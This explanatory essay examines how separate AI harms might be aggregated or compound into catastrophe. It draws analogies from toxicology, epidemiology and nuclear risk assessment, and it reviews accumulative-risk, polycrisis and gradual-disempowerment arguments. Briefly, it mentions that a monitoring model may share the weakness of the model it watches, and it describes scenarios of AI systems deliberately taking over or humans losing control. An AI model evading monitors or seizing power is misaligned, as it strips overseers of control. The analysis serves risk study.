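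The rate of dollars per death also varies within the scale. MIT FutureTech, the research group behind the study, publishes the full version, which has ten types of harm. The top of the "substantial" level is 99 deaths or $100 million, which is about $1 million per death. The top of the "severe" level is a million deaths or $10 billion, which is $10,000 per death. The levels therefore can't be used as an exchange rate, though this variation is not necessarily a mistake in a scale meant for sorting harms into broad levels.

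Health researchers often use a different unit, the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), which is the loss of one year of healthy life. They add the years people lose by dying early to the years people live with an illness or injury, multiplying each year of illness or injury by a weight between 0 and 1 for how bad the condition is. Dying 40 years early counts as 40 DALYs, and living for ten years with a condition weighted at 0.2 counts as two.

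DALYs would work well for comparing a pandemic with a wave of depression, and unlike the value of a statistical life, they don't depend on what people can afford to pay. But they don't count stolen savings unless the theft damages someone's health, and they don't count a rigged election. Money can cover a wider range of harms, but it counts a $1,000 loss the same for a pensioner with no savings as for a millionaire. Any unit will leave out most of the harm from some of the 24 risks.

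The study avoided this problem by not adding different types of harm together. If a risk could cause several types, experts had to rate it at the highest level that any of them reached. A risk that led to 900,000 deaths, $9 billion in losses and an authoritarian takeover in one country would therefore be rated severe overall, because each of those harms is severe on its own. The rule avoids comparing deaths with elections, but it also assumes that harms of different types can't add up to a catastrophe if each is below the catastrophic level. The scale therefore can't be used to test whether many moderate harms of different types can equal one disaster.

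It is less clear how the experts treated harms that build up over time. The survey asked how likely each level of harm was "over the next 5 years", which could mean a single event or the total for the period. One expert thought that even with mitigations, it would be hard to keep the cost of AI discrimination under $20 billion a year. Over five years that adds up to $100 billion, the threshold for catastrophe. An expert who added up the years would rate this harm at least one level higher than an expert who considered each year separately, even if they agreed on the facts.

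The catastrophic level also has no upper limit. Its financial range is $100 billion to "10T+", so a 21.5% chance of catastrophe could mean $21.5 billion of expected harm, or $2.15 trillion, or more. The study provides the least information about the top of this range, but as the previous section explained, the largest disasters can account for most of the expected total when harms are heavy-tailed.

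### Why severity scores don't add

The numbers 1 to 5 are ordinal, meaning they rank the levels without measuring the distance between them. Adding the scores makes sense only if the steps are equal, but in the study each step up to "severe" multiplies the financial loss by a hundred. Two "substantial" harms would score 6 in total, more than the 5 for a catastrophe, though together they would cost at most $200 million. It would take at least a thousand substantial harms to reach $100 billion.

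Saeri and colleagues average scores instead of adding them, but averaging requires the same assumption. MIT FutureTech's *Severity × Likelihood*, a chart of the results, gives a worked example. Suppose a risk has a 20% chance of being negligible (1), 30% of being minor (2), 30% of being substantial (3), 15% of being severe (4) and 5% of being catastrophic (5). Its expected severity is 2.55, the sum of each level's number multiplied by its probability.

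The chance of catastrophe contributes 0.25 of this (5% of 5), or about a tenth. Measured in financial losses, it contributes more than three-quarters of the expected total ($5 billion of about $6.5 billion), even if every catastrophe costs only the minimum of $100 billion and every lesser harm costs the maximum for its level.

Because the levels rise by roughly equal multiples, an average like this resembles an average order of magnitude, which describes the typical outcome fairly well. But expected harm depends much more on the worst outcomes. For example, a risk that is certain to cause substantial harm scores 3, while a risk with a 40% chance of catastrophe and a 60% chance of negligible harm scores 2.6, even though its expected loss is at least 400 times as large.

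This is why environmental harm and misalignment can rank below false information even though they are more likely to cause a catastrophe. It also explains why competitive dynamics ties with weapons and cyberattacks at 3.49, although their chances of catastrophe differ by more than four percentage points. The catastrophic probabilities are probably a better starting point for judging which AI risks carry the most expected harm than the study's list of "most severe" risks, which should be treated with some caution.

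Many organisations rank risks with a risk matrix, a grid with likelihood on one side and severity on the other, in which each cell has a priority such as "medium" or "high". The risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox showed in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?* (2008) that a matrix can give the higher priority to the smaller of two risks, and that the danger of this is greatest when the likely harms are mild and the severe harms unlikely. Comparisons between many moderate harms and one catastrophe usually fit that pattern.

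### Two other ways to score AI risk

Vei, Giudici and colleagues (2025), in *AI Harmonics*, accept that AI harms can mostly be ranked but not measured. They note that even the curators of a public database of AI incidents often rate the same incident's severity differently. Their method uses incidents reported in another public collection, the AIAAIC Repository. Annotators sort the harms into types and rank the types by severity. A metric called AIH then measures how concentrated each category of harm is, using a variation on the Gini coefficient, the usual measure of income inequality. Political and physical harms were the most concentrated, and Vei and colleagues conclude that these deserve urgent attention. The ranking of categories stayed much the same when they changed the order of severity or added noise to the annotations.

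Measuring how concentrated harm is may help a regulator decide where to look first, but it cannot produce a total because it doesn't measure the amount of harm. A Gini coefficient likewise stays the same if everyone's income doubles. A common type of harm could be evenly spread and still do far more damage overall than a rare, highly concentrated one. The data also include only incidents that somebody noticed and reported, so slow harms such as lower wages are likely to be missing.

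Vei and colleagues compare AIH with the Criticality Index, an older metric developed for cyber risk that averages the ranks of harms. They treat a strong correlation between the two as confirmation that AIH works, but it is weaker evidence than they suggest. They also explain that on purely ordinal data each metric is a linear transformation of the other, which guarantees a strong correlation. Averaging ranks also brings back the assumption that all the steps between ranks are equal.

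CENTRY, the framework by Banerjee and Raju that splits one AI system's risk into parts for its data, hardware and models, is instead meant to keep a deployed system's risk within a budget that the organisation has set in advance. It monitors the system and predicts how the system will interact with its surroundings. When the prediction is wrong, CENTRY identifies which of the three parts is the most likely source of trouble, updates its estimates and can restrict the system's use of that part.

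CENTRY therefore estimates where a single system's risk comes from, not how much fraud or unemployment AI will cause. Its definition of risk includes a loss function, which assigns a size to every possible harm, so expected harm can be calculated by simple addition. But CENTRY has no direct measurements of the loss function or the probabilities of the outcomes. Someone still has to decide how a leaked medical record compares with a lost job, the same problem Saeri and colleagues faced with their severity scale.

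### Harms that have already happened

Online crime is one of the easier harms to measure because victims can report how much money they lost. Victims reported $16.6 billion in losses to the FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center for 2024, according to its April 2025 report. Five years at that rate would total $83 billion, not far below the study's threshold for catastrophe.

The figure understates online crime because it omits victims who didn't report their losses and nearly everyone outside the United States. It also leaves out victims' distress and the money other people spend on protecting themselves. But it almost certainly overstates the harm from AI, since it covers all internet crime, much of which would have happened without AI.

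Environmental harm is easy to measure in the wrong units. The International Energy Agency estimated in 2025 that data centres used about 415 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2024, around 1.5% of the world's consumption. PPC Land reports that the agency expects this to more than double by 2030, and that a 2026 study found land surfaces warming by about 2°C on average after a data centre starts operating nearby. These figures don't measure harm, because the damage from the electricity depends on how it was generated, and the damage from the heat depends on who lives there. AI also accounts for only part of what data centres do.

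Other harms have no agreed total. Vei and colleagues give the example of a Dutch system that wrongly identified thousands of families as childcare benefit fraudsters. The money these families lost could be added up, but their government also treated them unequally, and that harm has no obvious price.

All these figures depend on what would have happened otherwise. One expert in Saeri and colleagues' study pointed out that 200 graphic designers who each lose a $50,000 job for a year have suffered more than $1 million of harm, even if AI benefits everyone else. That is right for gross harm, but the net effect on society could still be positive. Another expert described a formula that overestimates kidney function in some groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants. If the alternative is an accurate but expensive blood test, the formula may cause dozens or hundreds of deaths a year.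 But some of those patients have insurance that wouldn't pay for the test, and the formula may not have harmed them.

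## How do other fields combine many separate risks?

Toxicologists, epidemiologists and nuclear engineers often have to combine risks that they measured separately, and in each field simple addition or multiplication can give badly wrong results. Adding the separate effects of weak chemicals can greatly underestimate their combined effect. Adding up the deaths due to each cause of heart disease gives a total higher than the actual number of deaths. Multiplying the failure rates of backup generators can make a power plant seem many times safer than it is.

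### Chemical mixtures

Toxicologists mostly use two methods to predict the effect of a mixture, depending on whether the chemicals act in the same way. Adding the effects of the ingredients would be simpler, but it can't be right in general, because if ten chemicals each kill 15% of the cells in a dish, together they can't kill 150%.

Independent action is the method for chemicals that act in different ways. It uses the formula for the chance that at least one of several independent events happens, since a cell survives the mixture only if it survives every ingredient. The ten chemicals would then kill 1 − 0.85^10, or 80%, of the cells. Small effects can still build up under this method. Kortenkamp, in *Endocrine Disruption*, calculates that 100 chemicals that each produce 1% of the maximum effect would together produce 63% of it, and that even at 0.1% each they would produce 9.5%.

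Dose addition is the method for chemicals that act on the same target, so that one can replace another. It adds doses instead of effects, after dividing each dose by the amount that would produce some chosen effect alone:

c₁/D₁ + c₂/D₂ + … + cₙ/Dₙ

Here cᵢ is the amount of chemical i in the mixture and Dᵢ is the amount that would produce the effect alone. The mixture produces the effect when the sum reaches 1. If 10 mg of chemical A alone or 40 mg of chemical B alone would produce the effect, so would 5 mg of A with 20 mg of B, because 5/10 + 20/40 = 1.

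The two methods disagree most when the effect rises faster than the dose. On one common S-shaped curve, the effect as a share of its maximum is d²/(1 + d²), where d is the dose divided by the dose that produces half the maximum effect. At d = 0.1, the effect is 1%. For eight chemicals at that level, independent action predicts a combined effect of about 8%, the same as adding the eight effects. Dose addition treats them as a single dose of 0.8 and predicts 39%. If the effect were proportional to the dose at low levels, all three predictions would be nearly the same.

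Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp (2002), in *Something from "nothing"*, tested these predictions on eight chemicals that weakly mimic oestrogen, including bisphenol A and several industrial pollutants. They measured how yeast engineered to respond to oestrogen reacted to different doses of each chemical alone, and used the results to estimate the concentration of each that would have 1% of the maximum effect. They then mixed all eight, each at half its own estimated concentration, which was too low for any one chemical to have a measurable effect by itself.

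The mixture had a clear effect, close to what dose addition predicted. The predictions from independent action and plain addition were both far too low. Eight half-doses add up to four times the dose that has a 1% effect. On the curve above, that would produce about 14% of the maximum effect, whereas adding the separate effects gives 2%. Kortenkamp stresses that this was not synergy, which is when chemicals together have a larger effect than a sound prediction based on their separate effects. Someone who had expected independent action would have mistaken the result for synergy.

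Part of the surprise comes from the phrase "no observed effect", which means only that an experiment couldn't distinguish the effect from noise. In a different test of the pesticide ingredient o,p'-DDT, Kortenkamp estimates that the highest dose with no observed effect had 9% of the maximum effect. The result also extends beyond yeast. *Accurate Prediction of the Response of Freshwater Fish to a Mixture* reports that in live fish, oestrogenic chemicals at individually ineffective concentrations had a combined effect of more than 50%.

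A regulator without full dose-response curves can use a simpler form of dose addition, the hazard index. The regulator divides each exposure by its safe limit and adds the results. Suppose someone's exposure to three pesticides is 4, 1 and 6 units, and the limits are 10, 2 and 20. The index is 0.4 + 0.5 + 0.3 = 1.2. Every exposure is within its limit, but the total is above 1, so the mixture needs a closer look. The index doesn't predict how many people will fall ill, partly because some safe limits have wider safety margins than others.

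Dose addition would be a poor guide if chemicals often strengthened one another's effects. Martin, Scholze and colleagues (2021), in *Ten years of research on synergisms and antagonisms in chemical mixtures*, collected 1,220 mixture experiments and rechecked 388 in which the original researchers had reported that chemicals interacted. In 65% of these, the dose that produced the effect was within a factor of two of the prediction from dose addition. In 20%, the chemicals strengthened one another's effects beyond that range, and in the other 15% they weakened them. The choice of baseline also affected how many mixtures looked synergistic. Of the 34 that the original researchers had judged against independent action, 21 looked synergistic by that baseline, but only eight did under dose addition.

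A factor of two is a lenient standard. Under a stricter one that allows errors of 20% to 25%, only 19% of the rechecked mixtures were additive. A few interactions were very strong. One mixture of five parabens, a family of preservatives, took effect at a hundredth of the predicted concentration. About 80% of the 1,220 experiments involved only two or three chemicals, so they provide little evidence about large mixtures.

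In *Quantifying Synergy*, Cedergreen (2014) also used the factor of two and found synergy in 7% of 194 pesticide pairs, but in 26% of 136 pairs of antifoulants, the chemicals that keep ships' hulls clean. According to *Mixture Toxicity in Human Health*, a 2026 review, most reports of synergy come from concentrations higher than people typically encounter. For most mixtures, then, the main danger probably comes from many small doses adding up rather than amplifying one another's effects.

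### Deaths with several causes

Epidemiologists measure the effect of a risk factor with the population attributable fraction, which is the share of a disease that would disappear if exposure to that factor fell to its safest level and nothing else changed. The fractions for separate risk factors can add up to more than 100% of the disease.

Suppose 100 people die of heart disease. Sixty of them would have lived if they hadn't smoked, and 70 would have lived if they had had normal blood pressure. Both figures are correct, but they add up to 130% because 40 people are counted in both. Those 40 died only because they had both risk factors, so removing either one would have saved them. Together the two factors account for 60 + 70 − 40 = 90 deaths.

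Real totals can be much higher. *Estimating risk factor attributable burden* gives a sum of almost 270% for ischaemic heart disease, which narrowed arteries cause, and 133% for lung cancer.

Researchers often don't know how many deaths had several causes, so they treat the fractions as independent probabilities and combine them with the formula for independent action. For smoking and blood pressure, this gives 1 − 0.4 × 0.3 = 88%, close to the true 90%. If 55 of the deaths had needed both factors, the true figure would be 75%, but the formula would still give 88%. *Incident type 2 diabetes attributable to suboptimal diet in 184 countries* applies the formula to diet and warns that it can overestimate the joint fraction if the same people tend to have several bad eating habits.

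Researchers must make a further correction when one risk factor works through another, as salt does by raising blood pressure. If salt accounts for 10% of a disease, high blood pressure accounts for 50%, and 80% of salt's effect comes through blood pressure, the formula alone gives a joint fraction of 55%. To avoid counting the same pathway twice, researchers keep only the 2% that salt causes in other ways, which gives 1 − 0.98 × 0.5 = 51%.

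The Global Burden of Disease study makes this adjustment for 165 pairs of risk factors and diseases. Its latest results appear in *Burden of 375 diseases and injuries, risk-attributable burden of 88 risk factors* (2025). Together, the 88 risk factors account for 1.27 billion of the 2.80 billion healthy life years (DALYs) lost worldwide in 2023, or about 45%.

Another method assigns each death to a combination of causes instead of a single one. In the heart disease example, smoking alone accounts for 20 deaths, blood pressure alone for 30, both together for 40 and neither for 10, which adds up to 100. *Disease Attribution to Multiple Exposures Using Aggregate Data* develops a version of this method for researchers who have only summary statistics. The overlapping figures are still useful for some decisions. A government considering an anti-smoking campaign needs to know that ending smoking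 would prevent 60 deaths, even though lowering blood pressure could also have prevented 40 of them.

### Backups that fail together

Some nuclear accidents are too rare for anyone to estimate their frequency by counting them. Engineers instead use probabilistic risk assessment, which breaks an accident into smaller failures that happen often enough to measure. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) identifies the 1975 Reactor Safety Study, from the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), as the first large-scale use of the method's two main tools, event trees and fault trees. An event tree starts with a fault and branches at each safety system, which either works or fails. A fault tree starts with a failure and works backwards to the combinations of broken parts and human errors that could cause it.

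A hypothetical reactor loses outside power once every ten years and has two backup generators, each with a 1 in 100 chance of not starting. If these failures are independent, both generators fail 1 time in 10,000, so this sequence damages the reactor core about ten times per million years. In a second sequence, a pipe bursts once every thousand years and the emergency cooling then fails 1 time in 1,000, which adds one accident per million years. Analysts define the sequences so that no accident belongs to more than one. They can therefore add the frequencies, for a total of 11 accidents per million years.

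But the two generators might share a weakness. A flood could reach both, or a technician could make the same mistake while servicing each one. Engineers call this a common-cause failure, and Rausand and Lundteigen explain in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that it can cancel out the benefit of backups. The simplest way to account for it is the beta-factor model. According to the manual page *Beta Factor Model*, from the software company PTC, the model assumes that some fraction of each part's failures come from a cause that disables every part in the group.

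If the fraction is 5%, a shared cause disables both generators 5 times in 10,000, while independent failures disable both only 0.9 times in 10,000. The total is 5.9 in 10,000, about six times the earlier estimate, and the shared cause accounts for 85% of it. The plant's overall accident rate rises from 11 to 60 per million years.

Adding two more generators would barely help. The chance that all four fail would still be 5 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 million if they failed independently. More backups make separate failures less likely to coincide but don't prevent a shared cause from disabling them all, so the shared cause accounts for a growing share of the remaining risk. The NRC says in its guidance on judging the seriousness of shortcomings found in plant inspections that a greater potential for common-cause failure is often a substantial part of the risk.

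### What carries over to AI harms

AI harms have overlapping causes. A voice-cloning fraud might succeed only because a company released an insecure model and a bank skipped a check, so fixing either problem would have prevented it. If one team estimates the harm from insecure models and another the harm from careless banks, the sum of their figures could exceed the total harm from fraud. Headings such as "competitive dynamics" and "governance failure" in Saeri and colleagues' survey have the same problem, because they name causes, like smoking, rather than harms, like heart disease. A total is safer if it counts people's losses, each only once, while estimates by cause are better for choosing what to fix.

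Shared weaknesses are just as likely in AI. Jackson and colleagues, who drew on a workshop with 22 experts, point out that an AI model that is good at writing malware will probably also be good at helping it escape detection. If an attack needs both abilities and each has a 10% chance of being good enough, the chance that both are is 1% if they are independent, but 10% if they always occur together. Most current AI risk models assume independence. One practical reason is that a risk model with ten parameters has 45 pairs that could be correlated. Defences can have the same problem. If a company uses one copy of a model to monitor another, a single weakness could make both fail.

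Dose-response curves for AI harms, however, are missing. Silva, Rajapakse and Kortenkamp could predict the effect of their mixture because they had measured the curve for every ingredient and all eight acted on the same receptor. Nobody has measured how much less damage half as much disinformation would do, and most AI harms have no common target, though some might. If a family loses its savings to fraud and then a salary to automation, both losses affect its finances, so it makes more sense to add them before judging their effect than to judge each alone. Without something like a curve, we would still be guessing how much worse off the family would be.

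The hazard index needs less data, and it can combine harms in different units because it expresses each as a fraction of its own limit. Saeri and colleagues' scale rates the earlier example of 900,000 deaths, $9 billion in losses and an authoritarian takeover as only severe. With their catastrophe thresholds for deaths and losses as the limits, the index is 0.9 + 0.09 = 0.99, almost a catastrophe even without counting the takeover.

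But the index uses the scale's low dollar value for each death. At the US Department of Transportation's value, the $9 billion would add less than 0.001 instead of 0.09. The index lets us add different types of harm, but someone still has to choose limits that are equally bad.

AI also lacks a long record of failures. *Adapting Probabilistic Risk Assessment for AI* (2025) explains that traditional risk assessment relies on past failure data and systems that engineers understand well, whereas AI systems behave in new ways and in settings that change quickly. Insurers can check a flood model against past floods, but Jackson and colleagues note that the catastrophes AI risk models describe have not happened. Unlike pumps and generators, attackers and defenders also adapt to each other.

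The method is more promising for cybercrime. Jackson and colleagues describe a 2025 approach by Malcolm Murray and others that combines the frequency of attacks, their chance of success and the damage they do. It starts with historical data, and experts then estimate how much AI changes each of these. The records are still incomplete, because databases of software vulnerabilities typically don't show whether AI was involved.

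A sum over accident sequences also includes only the sequences that someone thought of. Workshop participants therefore suggested that many current methods may give only lower bounds on the risk from AI, though counting overlapping causes twice would raise the total. Such estimates can help a company decide which defence to strengthen first, but a total below some threshold is only weak evidence that the true risk is below it.

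## Can AI harms make one another worse?

People who estimate the cost of AI-enabled cyberattacks usually assume that society is otherwise working normally. If the attacks arrive together with disinformation and mass unemployment, they may do more damage than expected, or less. Even small interactions can greatly change the chance of a large total. Suppose the ten $20 billion harms occur independently. If none of them changes the damage done by the others, the chance that they total more than $100 billion is 38%. That chance rises to 62% if each pair of harms that both occur adds $2 billion of damage, and falls to 5% if each pair reduces the damage by $2 billion.

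Kasirzadeh, Bales, and *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) all argue that AI harms could reinforce one another until they cause an existential catastrophe. They describe believable mechanisms but don't measure how strong the effects are, and they pay much less attention to counteracting effects.

### Adding pairs to the sum

The simplest model of interaction adds one term for each pair of harms:

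total harm = Σ hᵢxᵢ + Σ bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

Here xᵢ is 1 if harm i happens and 0 if it doesn't, and hᵢ is the damage it would do alone. The second sum includes each pair once, and bᵢⱼ is the extra damage when harms i and j both happen. If bᵢⱼ is positive, the two harms make each other worse. If it is negative, they do less damage together than the sum of what each would do alone. If every bᵢⱼ is zero, the total is the plain sum.

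With n harms there are n(n − 1)/2 pairs, so the pairs soon outnumber the harms. Five harms make 10 pairs, ten make 45, and the 24 risks in Saeri and colleagues' survey make 276. This is why $2 billion per pair, a tenth of the size of one harm, has such a large effect on the ten harms:

| Effect of each pair | Total if all ten happen | Harms needed to pass $100 billion | Chance of passing it |
|---|---|---|---|
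| $4 billion more | $380 billion | 4 | 83% |
| $2 billion more | $290 billion | 5 | 62% |
| None | $200 billion | 6 | 38% |
| $2 billion less | $110 billion | 8 | 5% |

In practice, some pairs of harms would add to the total and others would reduce it. If 27 of the 45 pairs each added $2 billion and the other 18 each removed $2 billion, ten harms would total $218 billion, slightly more than their plain sum of $200 billion. A long list of pairs that make things worse is therefore weak evidence about the total until someone has also looked for pairs that make things better.

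Interaction also changes the earlier result that the expected total is $100 billion whether or not the harms tend to happen together. If each pair adds $2 billion when both of its harms happen, the expected total is $122.5 billion if the harms are independent and $145 billion if all ten happen together or not at all. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) therefore calls for estimating each loss inside the interacting system.

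Modest interactions between harms leave the total far below the higher thresholds for catastrophe. For all ten harms to total $10 trillion, each pair would have to add about $218 billion, nearly eleven times the damage of a single harm. If the effects compound instead, with each harm making the next 10% more costly, ten harms total $319 billion. To reach $10 trillion, each would have to make the next 83% more costly. Anyone who claims that moderate harms can interact to produce a catastrophe of that size must therefore assume either very strong interactions or a threshold beyond which society stops functioning.

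The number of pairs is also partly arbitrary, because it depends on how someone divides the harms. Splitting each of the ten harms in half leaves the plain sum at $200 billion but raises the number of pairs from 45 to 190. If each pair still added $2 billion, the interactions would add $380 billion instead of $90 billion, even though the total harm is really the same. The amount added for each pair therefore has to shrink when the harms are divided into smaller ones.

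Interaction is also different from a shared cause. *Expert Assessment* (2025), which covers AI's environmental risks, has an example of each. Whole sectors may come to rely on the same few AI models, so that a single fault, the shared cause, disrupts them all. Interaction could occur in a food system that uses AI for irrigation, pest control and logistics, if a failure spread and each breakdown caused the next. A wider variety of models would help with the first problem, while the second calls for ways to stop a failure from spreading, such as manual controls for irrigation.

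### The accumulative hypothesis

In Kasirzadeh's accumulative hypothesis, a shock eventually causes a weakened society to collapse beyond recovery. The alternative is a "decisive" catastrophe, which happens abruptly, typically because a superintelligent system pursues a goal that conflicts with human survival. Kasirzadeh compares accumulation to climate change, where each emission is minor but their combined effect may be irreversible.

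The argument borrows four stages from systems analysis, the study of how the parts of a complex system affect one another:

- A perturbation is an initial disturbance, such as a software bug in one AI model.
- It propagates when connected systems pass it on, as when one failed power station overloads others.
- It is amplified when each step enlarges the effect, or when the effect returns to its source and starts another round.
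- A transition occurs when the system crosses a critical threshold and changes abruptly, like glass that shatters under rising pressure.

Kasirzadeh illustrates the stages with the "perfect storm MISTER", a thought experiment set in 2040. The letters stand for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and erosion of trust, economic destabilization, and rights infringement. At first, these are separate problems. Criminals break into household devices, and propagandists use AI assistants to tailor false stories to each person. Automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% control more than 70% of the world's wealth.

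The problems then spread and grow. Hackers combine household devices into networks that can attack power grids. Fake messages that seem to come from friends make people doubt private communication as well as the news. Governments watch their citizens more closely, citizens resist, and governments respond with more surveillance. Trading algorithms react to one another so quickly that they magnify market swings.

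The transition starts with an AI-driven cyberattack on power grids across three continents. The blackouts crash financial markets that were already unstable, and riots follow. Years of disinformation have left people too divided to cooperate in restoring order. Small errors in AI systems become serious as conditions change, which disrupts hospitals and communications. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a global response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

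The story makes it easy to see why a blackout would do more damage in a society that is already divided and poor, but it is a less convincing example of moderate harms adding up. Kasirzadeh says that a modest disturbance could bring down a fragile system, but blackouts across three continents are not modest, and would very likely cost more than $100 billion by themselves. Losing 40% of jobs is not a moderate harm on most scales either. Some of the background harms also contribute little to the collapse. For example, terrorists in 2040 can design pathogens with AI, but no pathogen plays a part in the final sequence.

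The last step, from wars and widespread breakdown to permanent collapse, is the least explained. Sienicki and Sienicki point out that people live in many places and in very different conditions, so even an unprecedented global disaster would not necessarily kill everyone. Anyone arguing that extinction would follow has to explain why intervention, adaptation and survival would all fail, and anyone arguing that collapse would be permanent has to explain why no group of survivors could rebuild.

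Kasirzadeh considers the objection that past civilisations collapsed without ending humanity, and replies that the modern world is far more connected, as the rapid spread of COVID-19 and its economic effects showed. The pandemic is good evidence that shocks now spread quickly, but weaker evidence for unrecoverable collapse. The same connections helped researchers share data and develop vaccines within a year, and most economies recovered.

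### The polycrisis model

Bales reaches a similar conclusion through a more explicit argument based on three claims: enough of the possible AI harms will happen, their interactions will make the total much worse, and the result will cause or constitute an existential catastrophe. Bales argues only that each claim is plausible enough to investigate, which leaves open how plausible all three are together.

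The model starts from a world much like the present one. No single actor dominates it, change is slow enough for people to respond, and no AI agent pursues a goal without limit. The argument doesn't begin with a superintelligence, so it is useful for people who doubt the usual stories of AI takeover.

Bales discusses seven harms, which make 21 pairs, and gives a few examples of how pairs might interact. Cyberattacks could leak the knowledge needed to build weapons, and people alienated by inequality may be more susceptible to disinformation. But most of the argument rests on a broader mechanism, which is that some harms reduce society's capacity to deal with any problem. In the pairwise model, such a harm would have positive terms with all six others, so a few of them could make most of the pairs positive.

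AI harms might make one another worse in four ways. The first is through unemployment and inequality. Drawing on work by Peter Turchin and by Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson, Bales describes how rising inequality makes more people compete for elite positions. Those who fail may try to overthrow the existing elite, with support from others whom inequality has alienated. The resulting conflict can weaken the state for years.

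Harms can also exhaust the people and institutions that respond to them. At the peaks of the pandemic, Britain's health system had little capacity left for anything else. Repeated disasters can cause "disaster fatigue", in which communities lose both the means and the will to cope.

The other two mechanisms affect whether society tries to respond at all. Rich people can use private hospitals and live in gated communities, so those with the most power to fix a problem may notice it least. If disinformation leaves people in separate bubbles, they may be unable to agree on what the problem is.

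The evidence for exhaustion is probably the best of the four, because it was seen during the pandemic. But one disaster fatigue study Bales cites is a case study of the Blue Mountains in Australia, and a region can get outside help, while a whole world in crisis could not. The argument about elites seems to fit some harms better than others. Money can buy a place in a private hospital, but it protects less against a pandemic or a failure of the banking system.

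Bales then describes three routes from weakened capacity to existential catastrophe:

- Power could become extremely concentrated. A few states or companies would gain most from AI, use it for surveillance and autonomous weapons, and face institutions too weak to stop them. If they kept control for long enough, humanity could permanently lose the chance of a much better future.
- People could lose control without anyone seizing it. Groups that hand decisions to AI would outcompete those that don't, until AI systems made most of the important choices. They might pursue easily measured targets, such as GDP, at the expense of wellbeing.
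- AI systems could take over deliberately. They would find this easier if people had already handed them a lot of power and could no longer organise a response.

The first route seems to conflict with the earlier steps, since a harm that weakens governments should make it harder for them to dominate everyone. Bales answers that some states may grow stronger while others weaken, or that a weak state may fall to a coup whose leaders then build a strong one. Either is possible, but then weaker capacity does not lead to catastrophe by itself, because the outcome also depends on who loses capacity and who gains it.

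In the takeover route, the moderate harms make a separate catastrophe more likely, so they don't have to add up to anything enormous themselves. Bales notes that weakened societies would also be more vulnerable to pandemics and nuclear war. In the example of the ten harms and the $10 trillion pandemic, if the harms raised the chance of the pandemic from 1% to 2%, they would add $100 billion of expected harm, as much as their own expected damage. This may be the most important kind of interaction for comparing moderate harms with a catastrophe, and estimates made one channel at a time leave it out.

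### Gradual disempowerment

Kulveit and colleagues are concerned that people could steadily lose influence over the economy, culture and government until they can no longer get it back. They describe this as a catastrophe that might happen without any disaster.

Kulveit and colleagues argue that governments and companies serve people partly because of votes and consumer choices, but also because they depend on human work. About 60% of US GDP pays for labour, and consumer spending, funded largely by wages, makes up about 70%. Governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, any of whom can refuse to cooperate. If AI systems do most of this work, governments and companies will have less reason to keep people satisfied. Kulveit and colleagues compare this to states that live on oil revenue, which depend less on taxes and often give their citizens less say.

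People might remain rich throughout. In what the paper calls "relative disempowerment", human incomes are high and the economy is growing, but an ever larger share of economic activity serves purposes that people didn't choose. In "absolute disempowerment", AI systems outbid people for land and energy, and people struggle to meet basic needs. A tally of financial losses would show the second case but could miss the first entirely. Adding up harms is therefore an especially poor way to assess this risk, because the total could look small, or even negative, until it was too late to change course.

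Kulveit and colleagues give several reasons why governments might fail to correct the economy, and why voters might fail to correct governments. People with power in one system can use it to gain influence in another, as tobacco companies did when they spent money to shape laws and public attitudes. Fixing one system can also leave people more exposed to another. If a government taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, it protects people against the loss of their wages, but they then rely on a government that no longer needs their taxes.

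Their remaining reason is that companies, governments and individuals all have incentives to replace people with AI. In the terms used here, these incentives are a shared cause, and they would weaken all three systems at once even if none of the systems affected the others.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines a smaller version of the problem in how people use language models. It counts deferring to an AI system as disempowerment when this distorts someone's view of reality or value judgements, but deference alone doesn't qualify. This could contribute to Kulveit and colleagues' scenario if teams of people and AI systems work in this way and outcompete people working alone, since more important work could then drift away from human values. But evidence that some individuals are losing control of their own judgements would not show that humanity is losing control of its institutions.

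### Harms that reduce other harms

One harm can also make others smaller. During the COVID-19 pandemic, distancing and travel restrictions nearly eliminated seasonal flu in many countries for a year. The pandemic also delayed treatment for other illnesses, so the same disaster reduced one harm and worsened others.

Bales accepts that AI harms could do the same. A dramatic accident might lead to careful regulation that reduces other harms. Suppose one of the ten $20 billion harms is such an accident, and the new rules cut the damage from each of the other nine by 20%. The ten harms then cost $164 billion in total. Without the accident, the other nine would have cost $180 billion, so the accident lowers the total by $16 billion even after counting the $20 billion of damage it does.

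Bales also sets aside AI's benefits, including the possibility that AI improves cyber defence more than attack or makes governments more capable. That is reasonable for a paper about how things could go badly wrong, and Bales acknowledges that a full account would include dampening interactions. But because the model covers mainly interactions that make harms worse, we can't use it to judge whether AI harms make one another worse on balance.

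Regulation probably slows some harms more than others. A fatal accident is easy to notice and blame on someone, but a slow fall in wages or trust has no single moment that would prompt a new law. If most moderate harms are gradual like this, they may build up further before anyone responds.

Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, criticises both Kasirzadeh and Kulveit and colleagues for including only feedback that increases the risk. In their scenarios, society slides towards disaster with little opposition, but people have often resisted technologies that threatened their livelihoods. English textile workers broke machines in 1811 and 1812, farm workers destroyed threshing machines in the 1830s, and screenwriters went on strike in 2023 partly to limit the use of AI. Jedlička also expects the effects of AI to differ between countries, which makes a uniform global decline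 less likely. The European Union, for example, may absorb job losses better than the United States because it has stronger worker protections.

The criticism that both papers include only harmful feedback is too strong. Kasirzadeh's diagram of accumulating risk uses a zigzag line to allow for local recoveries, and Kulveit and colleagues discuss at some length why checks might fail. But neither paper says how strong public resistance would have to be to stop the process, and Jedlička is right that this matters.

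Resistance wouldn't necessarily reduce the total harm either. The machine-breakers had little lasting effect, and Jedlička thinks conflict over AI could become violent or end in repression. Jedlička's own proposal, a "social singularity", is a sudden social upheaval that people bring about because they expect transformative AI. It might halt dangerous AI development, but it could also add to the total harm.

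Other philosophers have been more receptive. In *AI Survival Stories, Types of Risk, and the Precautionary Principle*, Vredenburgh relies heavily on Kasirzadeh's distinction to argue that a model of AI risk by Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne needs to allow for more causes of existential threat. This argument supports including accumulation as a possible cause, but it isn't evidence that accumulation is more likely.

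### Recovery and the missing threshold

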